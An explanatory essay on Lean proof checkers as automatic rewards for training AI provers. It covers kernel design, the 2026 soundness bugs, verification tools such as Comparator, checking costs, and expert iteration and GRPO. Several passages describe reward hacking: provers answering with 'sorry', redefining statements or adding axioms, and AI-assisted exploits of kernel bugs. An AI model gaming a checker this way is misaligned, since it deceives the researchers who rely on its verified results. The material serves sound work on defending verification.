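# Proof checkers as automatic feedback for training mathematical AI

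## Why a proof checker might let an AI teach itself mathematics

A proof assistant is a computer program that checks mathematical proofs. Someone writes a claim and its proof in a language precise enough for a machine to process, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Mathematicians have used such programs since the 1970s and have confirmed famous results with them, such as the four-colour theorem. More recently, AI researchers have begun using them to train AI systems. A system that learns by practice needs a signal that separates its good attempts from its bad ones, and a proof assistant provides that signal automatically for mathematics. Some researchers think this could let an AI go well beyond what it can learn from human proofs.

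Most of this work uses Lean, a proof assistant and programming language that Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013. Its users have built Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and proved theorems, so someone trying to prove a new result about prime numbers can import Mathlib and build on it. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known AI system trained with Lean, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

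### What a formal proof looks like

A proof in a journal leaves gaps for a trained reader to fill, but every step of a formal proof must appeal to an earlier definition or theorem. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, the official Lean textbook, explains that this chain of appeals ends in a small set of axioms. Twentieth-century logicians showed that nearly all ordinary proofs could be written this way in principle. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, connect this with mathematicians' unusual ability to agree on whether an argument is valid. For example, in 2011 Edward Nelson claimed that the Peano axioms, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, contradict one another, but he withdrew the claim after others pointed out a subtle flaw in his argument.

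A small theorem adapted from the Lean textbook is that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true.

```
theorem and_commutative (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun h => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

- `theorem and_commutative` gives the theorem a name.
- `(p q : Prop)` introduces p and q, which stand for any two propositions.
- `p ∧ q → q ∧ p` is the formal statement. The symbol `∧` means "and", and `→` means "if … then".
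- `:=` marks the end of the statement. Everything after it is the proof.
- `fun h =>` means "suppose h is a proof of p ∧ q".
- `And.right h` extracts the proof of q from h, `And.left h` extracts the proof of p, and `And.intro` joins them, in the new order, into a proof of q ∧ p.

Lean treats a statement as a type (in programming, a category of data, such as "whole number" or "text") and a proof as an item of that type. To check the proof, Lean confirms that the item on the second line has the type on the first. This check is mechanical and doesn't depend on what p and q are about. If the author had forgotten to swap the halves, the second line would prove p ∧ q, the types would not match, and Lean would reject the proof. A small, trusted part of Lean called the kernel does the final check.

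People usually build longer proofs with tactics, commands that carry a proof one step forward. The same theorem with tactics:

```
theorem and_commutative' (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  constructor
  · exact And.right h
  · exact And.left h
```

After `intro h`, Lean displays one hypothesis (h, a proof of p ∧ q) and one goal (q ∧ p). The tactic `constructor` splits the goal into two, q and p, and each `exact` line proves one of them. The tactics build a proof of the same kind as the one-line version, and the kernel checks that proof, as the university course notes *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* point out.

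### Learning from the verdict

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model makes attempts, some earn a reward, and training makes choices like the rewarded ones more likely. With Lean, the model sees the current hypotheses and goals and proposes a tactic. Lean runs the tactic and returns either an error or a new set of goals. The attempt succeeds if no goals remain and the kernel accepts the result.

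The usual alternatives to a proof checker are to train a model to imitate human work or to have people rate its answers. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that ratings limit performance, because a model cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They favor "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. A verdict from Lean is grounded in this sense. Lean accepts any proof whose steps are valid, even if the proof is strange or uses an idea that no mathematician would have tried.

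Mathematics needs automatic feedback because proofs are hard to check by hand. School problems often have numerical answers, which a program can compare with an answer key. Advanced problems mostly ask for a proof, and the survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) notes that there is no simple way to check proofs outside formal systems. Human checking is slow at every level. According to *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023), students learning to write proofs usually wait a week or more for a grader's comments. Klowden and Tao describe research papers of over a hundred pages that referees do not always check line by line.

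### The argument in five premises

The computer scientist Christian Szegedy made an early and ambitious version of the argument in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Szegedy proposed a system that would learn to translate mathematics from ordinary language into formal language (autoformalization) and to prove things at the same time. Each skill would produce training data for the other, because a better prover can fill larger gaps in an informal argument and a better translator supplies more statements to work on. In a 2019 draft, Szegedy aimed at "open-ended self-improvement" and expected machines to surpass humans in general reasoning within a decade, with a superhuman mathematician as the first step. The newsletter Silicon Reckoner responded to a milder forecast of Szegedy's, a "human level" mathematical reasoner within the decade,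 by asking which humans set the level. The complaint is fair, but the feedback loop could work without an agreed definition of human level.

*Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) calls formal methods indispensable for further progress in AI for mathematics, partly because proof assistants give automatic feedback. Hubert and colleagues argue for Lean as a training environment, and Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof as an example of a broader shift from training on human data to learning from experience. David Silver is an author of both of these last two works, so they are not independent sources.

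None of these authors sets the argument out as a list, but it needs five premises:

1. The checker does not accept false proofs.
2. Checking is cheap.
3. Problems to practise on never run out.
4. A learner can gain from them.
5. Proving formal statements is progress in mathematics.

If all five hold, an AI can keep advancing mathematics without needing a human to grade its work, for as long as someone pays for the computers.

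Premise 1 has to hold more strictly for training than for ordinary use. A mathematician who finds a bug in Lean will probably report it, but reinforcement learning pushes a model toward whatever earns reward, so it would push the model to exploit a bug that lets false proofs through. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, describes a bug of this type that Lean's developers had to deal with in 2026.

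Premise 2 matters because training takes an enormous number of attempts, nearly all of them useless at first. The premise seems safe for short proofs but becomes less so as proofs grow. The Xena post reports that its writer ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeded only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

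The evidence for premise 3 concerns quantity. Google DeepMind turned about one million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements for AlphaProof. Many of these were presumably poor translations, but Hubert and colleagues point out that AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove them. It is harder to say whether the supply contains enough problems worth solving. Szegedy conceded in his draft that nobody knew how to steer a search automatically toward interesting theorems, so he recommended human mathematics as the source.

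Premise 4 is empirical, and even a perfect checker with infinitely many problems would not guarantee it. If a model fails every attempt at a problem, all the attempts earn the same reward, so the model can't learn from the verdicts which attempt came closest. It needs problems it can solve some of the time. AlphaProof is evidence that a model can keep improving by working through such problems, at least in competition mathematics. According to Silver and Sutton, it started with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by humans and then generated a hundred million more.

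Premise 5 is partly a claim about what mathematics is for. Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches what a mathematician meant. *AIProver* (2026), a paper on automatic formalization, assigns that check to a separate judge. Even a correct proof of the right statement may not be enough. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, treats solving and verifying as the early stages of a longer process in which mathematicians also explain a result, digest it and work it into the standard theory of the field. Hubert and colleagues concede that AlphaProof worked with a fixed library of concepts, whereas research also requires inventing new ones. So even if the first four premises are true, the loop could produce a great many theorems that do little to advance mathematics.

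### Finding a proof and checking one

This approach relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Suppose that at each point in a proof there are 50 plausible tactics, and that the shortest proof takes 20 of them. A blind search might have to try a large share of the 50²⁰ (roughly 10³⁴) possible sequences, while checking one sequence only requires running 20 tactics.

In general the gap is worse than this. A simple program could list every possible proof in order of length and check each one. It will eventually reach a proof of the statement if one exists. Otherwise it runs forever, and an observer can never tell whether there is no proof or the program just hasn't reached it yet. This is a case of the halting problem, deciding whether a given program will ever stop, which no program can solve in every case. Szegedy pairs it with the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive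 whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Anyone can test a given number with a few lines of code, but no amount of testing covers them all, and nobody had found a proof when Szegedy wrote.

A proof checker such as Lean needs no mathematical talent to train a talented prover, because it only has to confirm each step. A human grader has to follow the argument, and a strong enough student will eventually write proofs the grader can't follow. There is still a limit to how far a prover can surpass its checker, because some proofs are huge. One computer-generated proof that Szegedy mentions, about colouring Pythagorean triples, takes up 200 terabytes.

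A proof checker also makes a low success rate tolerable. Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran AI agents on 353 open problems from Paul Erdős's list. Their best agent solved 9, at a few hundred dollars per problem. If mathematicians had to check every proof themselves, a success rate of about 3% would be too low to be useful. Lean does the checking, so failed proofs use computing time but no mathematician has to read them. A much simpler agent, which alternated between writing a proof and checking it in Lean, solved the same 9 problems, though at a higher cost on the hardest ones.

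### How far the comparison with Go holds

The usual precedent is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. It surpassed the best human players in all three. Go and Lean share the two properties that made this possible: exact rules and an unambiguous result. A computer can therefore make millions of attempts without needing a person to judge them.

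The differences are large, though, and Szegedy listed several of them in advance. Mathematics has no opponent. In self-play, the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner, so the games stay challenging but winnable, and nearly every game produces a winner to learn from. A theorem does not get easier for a beginner. Most early attempts at a hard one fail, and a failure does not show that the statement is false.

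Mathematics also lacks a single starting position like Go's empty board, from which play reaches every position that matters. A prover therefore needs a vast and varied supply of formal statements to prove from outside, as Hubert and colleagues explain. This makes premise 3 a substantive assumption for mathematics, though it would hardly be worth stating for Go.

Lean also has no fixed list of moves. A Go player chooses among at most 361 points or passes, whereas a Lean tactic is text that can cite any theorem in Mathlib or introduce a new object. One example in Hubert and colleagues' paper is a tactic that defines p as the smallest factor of n! + 1 other than 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. This definition is the central idea of a classic proof that there are infinitely many primes, and no standard list of moves would include it.

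Szegedy's remaining worry was that mathematics is broader than Go. Strong Go players all need much the same knowledge, because each has to be able to answer the others' moves. Mathematics consists of loosely connected fields with their own styles of argument, and Szegedy thought that compressing all of those skills into one system might be much harder, "if not impossible". So although AlphaZero shows that practice with reliable feedback can take a program past human level, it is little help in estimating how much practice mathematics would need.

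### Feedback without a laboratory

Most sciences lack the properties that Go and Lean share. A chemist who wants to know whether a new material is strong has to make it and pull on it. Silver and Sutton hope that AI systems will also learn from such experience, through laboratory robots, telescopes and environmental sensors, but this feedback comes only as fast as the experiments run. Simulations are faster, but they are only as good as their match with the world. A proof checker doesn't have this limitation, because the only question about a formal statement is whether it follows from the axioms.

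This directly affects speed. AlphaProof's main training run used about 80,000 TPU-days, a TPU being Google's own AI chip. That would take a single chip over two centuries, but Hubert and colleagues note that it amounts to 4,000 chips running for 20 days. A laboratory that finished one experiment a day would need some 270,000 years to collect as many results as AlphaProof found proofs. The comparison somewhat overstates Lean's advantage, because a good experiment can yield far more information than one accepted proof, and laboratories can also work in parallel. But each additional laboratory needs staff, equipment and materials, and more money can't shorten a two-year clinical trial to a week. In mathematics, if the five premises hold, a company could speed up progress mainly by buying more chips.

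### Two senses of self-improvement

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced AlphaProof as a system that "trains itself". Each proof that Lean verified went back into training and made the model better at solving harder problems. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the same positive feedback loop, in which a stronger prover solves harder problems and so generates better data. This is self-improvement in a limited sense, because the prover gets better at proving, but its learning algorithm, network design and translation system change only if engineers change them.

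The phrase also has a stronger meaning, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI by writing the code, designing the training methods or running the research, and its successors do this even better. The newsletter One Percent Rule reports an example from an interview with Silver, in which DeepMind used reinforcement learning to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms that outperformed those people had designed.

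A prover that improves by learning from its own proofs could contribute to this stronger kind of improvement, but is not itself an example of it. Szegedy expected a connection because he thought a strong mathematical reasoner could also write programs and prove them correct. How much this would help depends on how much of AI research can be done by proof. Lean can check a theorem about a training method, but researchers mostly find out by experiment whether the method produces a better model, and training and testing one is sometimes slow and expensive.

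## How Lean checks a proof, what it costs and how far to trust it

Lean handles a proof in two stages. A large program called the elaborator reads the text, runs the tactics and builds a proof term, which is the whole proof as a single expression. The kernel then checks that this term has the type that states the theorem.

The small theorem that "p and q" implies "q and p" goes through both stages. Each tactic fills in part of the term. The question marks below stand for the parts still missing.

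| Tactic | Proof term so far |
| --- | --- |
| `intro h` | `fun h => ?` |
| `constructor` | `fun h => And.intro ? ?` |
| `exact And.right h` | `fun h => And.intro (And.right h) ?` |
| `exact And.left h` | `fun h => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)` |

Only the finished term, which is the same as the one-line proof, goes to the kernel. The kernel works out the term's type, starting with the innermost parts. `And.right h` has type q and `And.left h` has type p. `And.intro` combines these into a term of type q ∧ p, so the whole term has type p ∧ q → q ∧ p. This is the type in the theorem's first line, so the kernel accepts the proof.

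Sometimes two types look different, and the kernel has to compute to check whether they are equal. For example, the statement 2 + 2 = 4 has a one-word proof, `rfl`, which is Lean's proof that a thing equals itself. The kernel calculates that 2 + 2 is 4, which turns the statement into 4 = 4. This computation makes some proofs very short, but it also makes a proof's length a poor guide to how long Lean needs to check it.

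### Why the kernel is the part to trust

Tactics are programs, and anyone can write one. If a faulty tactic builds a faulty term, the kernel rejects it, so the worst outcome is a failed proof. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, describes the elaborator as "untrusted by design". Mathlib has more than 700 contributors, and a mathematician who cites one of its theorems doesn't need to trust the contributor who proved it. The same goes for a theorem proved by an AI, however strange the AI's method.

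A flawless kernel would not make proofs trustworthy if Lean's rules led to a contradiction, because every statement can be proved from a contradiction. Lean's rules are a form of type theory. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) traces type theory to Bertrand Russell, who introduced it after discovering that a careless notion of "set" contradicts itself. The other remedy from that decade was stricter axioms for sets, which grew into ZFC, the standard foundation of mathematics today.

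Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro showed that Lean's rules are consistent if and only if ZFC, the standard set theory, is consistent with the addition of infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) sharpen this result by proving that Lean's rules and the extended set theory yield exactly the same theorems about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Anyone comfortable with that set theory therefore has little reason to worry about Lean's logic, and the remaining worries are about the software.

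### Axioms and "sorry"

An axiom in Lean is a name with a type but no proof, which the kernel takes as given. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three:

- `propext` says that two propositions are equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal. For example, 1/2 and 2/4 are different pairs of numbers but the same fraction.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has one, without saying which. Proofs by contradiction depend on it.

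Users can add any statement as an axiom, including the theorem they are supposed to be proving. Lean therefore has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Rute (2025), writing on the Lean community's chat forum, accepted that an extra axiom might stand in for an important earlier result that is too hard to formalise, but thought each one makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

The placeholder `sorry` closes any goal without proving it. People use it to sketch a long proof and fill in the gaps later, so Lean compiles the file with a warning instead of an error. Lean treats `sorry` as an axiom that proves any goal, and it appears in the list of axioms. If a training program counted every file that compiles as a success, the prover would soon learn to answer every problem with `sorry`.

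### Buzzard's four questions

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind the Xena blog, described two opposite reactions. One was that the papers with Lean code must be correct. The other was that Lean had just had a serious bug, AI systems cheat when they can, and so the Lean code showed very little. Buzzard replied in November with four questions to ask about any claimed Lean proof, which Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists:

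1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the stated theorem?
4. Does the proof rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?

No program can settle the first question, because it concerns what a person meant. Lean will compile a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero and is therefore false. In the OpenAI release, Buzzard counted around 38 theorems out of 290 whose Lean code did not state the main result of the paper. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the middle of the paper. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the papers.

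The second question matters because, as Rute observed, AI-written proofs and those of cranks often don't compile. Compiling can also be dangerous, since tactics are programs and Lean runs them. Buzzard put Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can access) before compiling it, because unfamiliar code could in principle delete the files on the machine.

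The third question matters because code can compile without validly proving the intended theorem. A proof can depend on `sorry` or an extra axiom. Its author can change a definition so that a familiar-looking statement means something easier to prove, or add contradictory assumptions before the theorem. A program that runs during compilation can tamper with Lean's record of proved theorems.

How much of this to worry about depends on where the proof came from. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. It describes the blue check marks in Lean's editor as sufficient for honest attempts and recommends a tool called Comparator for anything possibly malicious.

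### How Comparator and SafeVerify work

Comparator takes two files. The person who wants a proof writes the challenge file, which contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. The prover supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package index, Comparator then goes through these steps:

1. It compiles each file in a sandbox and exports the result, so a solution that fails to compile goes no further.
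2. It confirms that the theorem is the same in both files, along with every definition that the statement uses.
3. It confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms, normally the standard three.
4. It sends everything in the solution through the kernel again, in a process where the solution's own programs are not running.

The first step addresses Buzzard's second question, and the others address the third. For instance, a prover gains nothing by redefining "prime", because the definition would no longer match the one in the challenge. Lean's developers built Comparator to support a series of AI mathematics competitions, where entrants have a motive to cheat.

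SafeVerify makes a similar comparison. It takes a target file that may contain `sorry` and a submission that should fill the gaps. It then replays the submission through the kernel and allows only the three standard axioms. The main difference is that SafeVerify reads Lean's compiled files directly. Comparator's developers avoid this because a sophisticated attacker could use such a file to attack the program that loads it.

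When a problem asks for an answer as well as a proof, Comparator can accept an answer that only restates the question. Suppose a prover must decide whether the Riemann hypothesis is true by supplying a proposition and proving it equivalent to the hypothesis. The expected answer is "true" or "false", but Comparator would also accept the Riemann hypothesis itself, since every statement is equivalent to itself. According to Comparator's documentation, a person or another program must always check such answers. Many competition problems ask for a number or a formula, so anyone who trains a prover on them has to deal with the same loophole.

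Comparator also assumes that the kernel is correct, which leaves Buzzard's fourth question.

### The bugs of 2026

Joachim Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that for years people had found very few bugs in Lean's kernel that could let a false proof through. Breitner, who works for the Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, saw this change in 2026 as AI models became very good at finding bugs.

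The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) reports a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The bug could make the kernel accept any statement, but only if a malicious program was running in the same process. Such a program could already cheat in cruder ways, and Comparator was safe because it runs the final check separately.

A worse bug was discovered within days. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that contained no `sorry`. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced the disproof to a flaw in the kernel and reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. The kernel skipped a check on one component in some complicated definitions of inductive types, which a user defines by listing the ways to build their members. De Moura's team had a fix ready an hour after the report.

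The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that this bug could make Comparator accept an invalid proof when Comparator used only the official kernel. Kumar's proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. Nanoda did not have the official kernel's bug, but that version had a different one, which its developers had just fixed, and the proof exploited both. Kumar believed that the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report of the nanoda bug. The episode is the best evidence that a capable model can help defeat two checkers at once, although de Moura points out that it took two separate bugs and an out-of-date checker.

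Daniel Selsam at OpenAI later used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find several more bugs in the official kernel, all of which nanoda caught. Like the bug behind the Collatz proof, they were reachable only through metaprogramming, which means writing programs that construct Lean definitions and proofs directly. Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming, but de Moura rejected the idea because an attacker could bypass the elaborator anyway. His argument is sound for Lean's design, but a company training a prover could still refuse submissions that contain such programs as an extra precaution, since ordinary proofs don't need them.

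In September, the security company Trail of Bits published a different kind of flaw. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows a few lines of Lean that appear to prove the theorem, with blue check marks. The flaw was in a function that extracts part of a text. For certain extreme inputs, the function's logical definition and its compiled version gave different answers, and one can derive a contradiction from that disagreement.

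Trail of Bits' proof used a Lean method that runs compiled code and trusts the result, which saves the kernel from repeating a long calculation. The kernel was not at fault. Each use of the method adds an axiom that the compiled code gave the right answer. This axiom appeared in Lean's list next to the standard three, so Comparator with its normal settings would have rejected the proof. Trail of Bits found the problem while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and Lean's developers fixed it within five days.

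All of these discoveries came from people looking for bugs or showing them off. Breitner writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to, only "publicity stunts" in which someone made the agent look sneaky. He is well placed to hear of such cases, but companies do not publish everything that happens in their training runs, where any working exploit would earn a reward. So far, models have been able to find such bugs when asked, but nobody has publicly shown one doing so on its own.

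### Independent and verified checkers

One protection is to check each proof with several kernels. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), disagreements between two independent kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone. Lean's developers run the Lean Kernel Arena, a public testing site where anyone can submit a checker. By December 2026 it had 36 checkers. The site runs each one on a collection of valid and invalid proofs and publishes its verdicts, running time and memory use. The tests now include the Collatz exploit.

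The benefit of using several checkers depends on how independent they are. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented a checker written in Lean that could check all of Mathlib and ran 20 to 50% slower than the official kernel. The checker's code for inductive types closely follows the official code, so it had the same bug in July 2026.

A more thorough protection is to prove that a checker works. In the summer of 2026, Breitner first used Anthropic's Claude to build a checker that instead justified each of its steps with a small proof in set theory, so that nobody would have to trust the checker as a whole. It handled a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use. Breitner then turned to con-leche, a checker that comes with a single proof covering everything it will ever accept. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, calls it the first Lean kernel that is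 both written in Lean and proven consistent. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

The theorem about con-leche is that any collection of definitions and proofs it accepts has a model in set theory. In such a model, every type corresponds to a set, and every term of that type corresponds to a member of the set. A false statement such as 0 = 1 corresponds to the empty set. A proof of it would have to correspond to a member of the empty set, which has none, so con-leche can never accept such a proof.

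This guarantee has conditions. The proof assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. The official kernel checked the proof, so a bug there could in theory have let a mistake through. Finally, the theorem is about con-leche's algorithm, but a computer runs a compiled version, which depends on Lean's compiler and its runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program uses. This last risk is realistic, since kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* described a memory error in the runtime in April 2026 that affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point.

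To reduce the risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The two versions rely on different compilers, which are very unlikely to have the same bug. Lean now includes con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and Carneiro's checker, and a single command runs a proof through all four and the official kernel. In November the Lean community used con-leche to help check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

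After these changes, the assumption that the checker accepts no false proofs looks better supported than it did before the bugs were found, at least for people who run the full set of checks. People training a model have to decide whether running all of them is practical.

### What a verdict costs

Lean spends most of its time loading the library and running the tactics, and little on the kernel's check that follows. De Moura reports that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, which are tasks that a computer runs side by side. Hales puts Mathlib at nearly 300,000 theorems, so each theorem takes less than three milliseconds of processor time on average.

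In *Kimina Lean Server*, Dos Santos, de Saxcé and colleagues (2025) measured the computing time for both stages together. Their server checks large batches of proofs for reinforcement learning and was used in training Kimina-Prover, a family of specialised provers. They timed it on 9,419 complete proofs, mostly of competition-style problems. In the table below, a core-second is one second of work by one core, or processing unit, of a computer. The last two columns are calculated from the measured times.

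| Cores | Total time (min:s) | Proofs per second | Core-seconds per proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 42:40 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| 16 | 21:48 | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| 32 | 11:33 | 13.6 | 2.4 |
| 64 | 7:56 | 19.8 | 3.2 |

Dos Santos and colleagues report an average of 0.051 seconds per proof on 64 cores, which is the total time divided by the number of proofs. A single proof takes a few seconds, but 64 run at once. Adding cores brings diminishing returns, since eight times as many cores finished the job only 5.4 times as fast.

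At the fastest rate, one machine could check about 1.7 million proofs a day. The hundred million proofs that AlphaProof generated would take it about two months to check, or 60 such machines about a day. But a training program also has to check failed attempts. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeded and failures took as long to check as successes, checking every attempt would take nearly 6,000 machine-days. A large AI company can afford that much computing, but a university department probably can't.

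Loading Mathlib takes up much of the checking time, because a fresh Lean process has to load the library before it can check even a three-line proof. The Kimina server keeps Lean processes running with common imports already loaded. It separates each submission's imports from the rest of the code and sends the proof to a process that has the libraries it needs. This reuse roughly halved the time for the 64-core run, from 15 minutes 28 seconds to 7 minutes 56 seconds. The server was also 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the next best tool. For AlphaProof, Google DeepMind went further and modified Lean itself to make it faster.

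Memory limits how many proofs the server can check at once. Each Lean process uses one core, so the server runs one process per core, and each needs memory for its libraries and the proof in progress. The test machine had 540 gigabytes of memory, or 7.5 gigabytes for each of its 72 virtual cores. An ordinary computer has far less memory, and the proofs in the test were short.

These measurements cover a weaker check than Comparator's. The Kimina server reports whether a proof compiles and passes on any errors and warnings, which answers Buzzard's second question and catches an undisguised `sorry`. It does not compare the statement with a trusted copy or run a second kernel. According to *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026), existing systems could compile proofs in parallel but could not verify them strictly at the scale that AI training needs, or keep each request isolated from the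 others. AXLE is a cloud service that aims to do both for millions of requests.

A training program can save money by compiling every attempt and running the strict checks only on those that appear to succeed, since these are the ones that earn a reward. Early in training, or on hard problems, apparent successes are a small fraction of the total, so the strict checks would add little to the cost.

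### Time limits and very large proofs

Some attempts never finish. A tactic is a program and can run forever, and a proof can require a calculation that would take centuries. Every training program therefore needs a time limit, and usually a memory limit too. When an attempt reaches the time limit, the program normally treats it as a failure, because the timeout doesn't show whether the proof was wrong or merely slow to check.

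Some correct proofs will therefore earn no reward. Dos Santos and colleagues raised the server's time and memory limits for their benchmark, but do not say how many of the 9,419 proofs would have failed under the normal limits. A limit in seconds also makes the verdict depend on the machine, since a proof that passes on an idle computer might fail on a busy one. Lean has a built-in limit that avoids this by counting units of work instead of seconds.

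A correct proof can also fail because Lean has changed since the proof was written. Dos Santos and colleagues prepared their benchmark from proofs that the dataset listed as complete, but they had to remove three that did not compile in their version of Lean and 26 that contained `sorry`.

Rejecting a correct proof does less harm than accepting a false one, because the model misses only one training example and may find a proof of the same theorem that checks faster on another attempt. But the correct proofs lost this way are mostly long or heavy in calculation, so a strict time limit trains a prover to produce arguments that Lean can check quickly. This may be useful for competition problems, but it could stop the prover from learning the methods it needs for research problems, where the only known proof may be long.

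The largest proofs can be far longer than the benchmark. Mathlib contains about 2.5 million lines, less than a fifth of the length of Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. De Moura mentions a project of over 50 million lines on the general Courtade–Kumar theorem, and proposals for libraries of more than a billion lines. If checking time grew in proportion to length, con-leche would need about 11 hours for a billion lines, which is tolerable for a result that people care about. Moving so much data from Lean to the other checkers is harder. De Moura wrote in October 2026 that the current method does not scale to projects of this size, and that Lean needs more compact files and a way to recheck only the parts that have changed.

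Few training programs would have a prover write millions of lines in one attempt. But as problems get harder and proofs get longer, each check takes more time and memory, so the same computers can check fewer attempts. If a prover needs a million attempts to learn something, one machine can check them all in less than a day at three core-seconds each, but it would need more than a century if each check took the whole machine an hour.

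## How verdicts from Lean train a prover: DeepSeek-Prover and Seed-Prover

Today's provers are language models, which write a proof as a sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and assign a probability to every possible next token. A training program uses Lean's verdicts to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that set these probabilities. Each verdict applies to the whole proof, so the training program has to determine which probabilities to raise, which to lower, and by how much.

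In 2024 and 2025, two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and ByteDance, published accounts of how they used Lean's verdicts to train provers. Newer systems have since overtaken these provers, so the scores below are out of date, but the accounts describe the training data and methods in enough detail to examine what those verdicts contributed.

### Expert iteration

The simplest method is expert iteration:

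1. Start with a model that can already prove some formal statements.
2. Have the model write many proof attempts for each statement in a large collection.
3. Check every attempt in Lean and throw away the failures.
4. Add the accepted proofs to the training data.
5. Train the model on the enlarged data, so that it becomes more likely to write proofs like these.
6. Go back to step 2 with the new model and the statements that are still unsolved. Stop when another round brings little improvement.

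In step 5, the model learns to imitate the accepted proofs, which it wrote itself. This can still make it better, because Lean has filtered out the incorrect proofs. If the model has a 1% chance of proving a statement in one attempt, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one proof in 100 attempts. Training on that proof makes similar proofs more likely, and some of these may prove statements that the model could not handle before.

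In *DeepSeek-Prover*, Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024) used expert iteration to train the first version of DeepSeek's prover, a model with 7 billion parameters. They collected about 870,000 competition and exercise problems from the web, had the model translate them into Lean, and kept about 712,000 formal statements after filtering. At least 20% of these were still false, so the model searched for a proof of each statement and a proof of its negation at the same time. Both kinds of proof went into training.

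The main test was miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 formal statements at the level of school exercises and competitions. Half are for validation during development, and half are for the final test. The scores below are pass@128, the share of problems the model solves in at least one of 128 independent attempts.

| Round | miniF2F validation | miniF2F test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 38.1% | 34.0% |
| 1 | 45.1% | 39.3% |
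| 2 | 49.2% | 41.4% |
| 3 | 54.5% | 45.1% |
| 4 | 59.4% | 46.3% |

The loop worked, but the last round added only 1.2 points on the test half. Adding more data also had diminishing returns. In a separate comparison, a model trained on 100,000 of the generated proofs scored 37.7% on the test half, while one trained on all 8 million, eighty times as many, scored 40.2%, a gain of 2.5 points.

The table also does not isolate the effect of Lean's verdicts, because the improved model translated the problems again in each round. Later rounds therefore had better statements as well as more proofs.

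### Group-relative policy optimisation

Expert iteration learns nothing from failed attempts. Group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is a reinforcement learning method that uses failures too. For each formal statement, the training program does the following:

1. It has the model write a group of n proofs.
2. It gives each proof a reward of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 otherwise.
3. It computes an "advantage" for each proof, which measures how much better the proof did than the rest of its group.
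4. It makes the tokens of proofs with a positive advantage more likely and those of proofs with a negative advantage less likely. The larger the advantage, the stronger the push.

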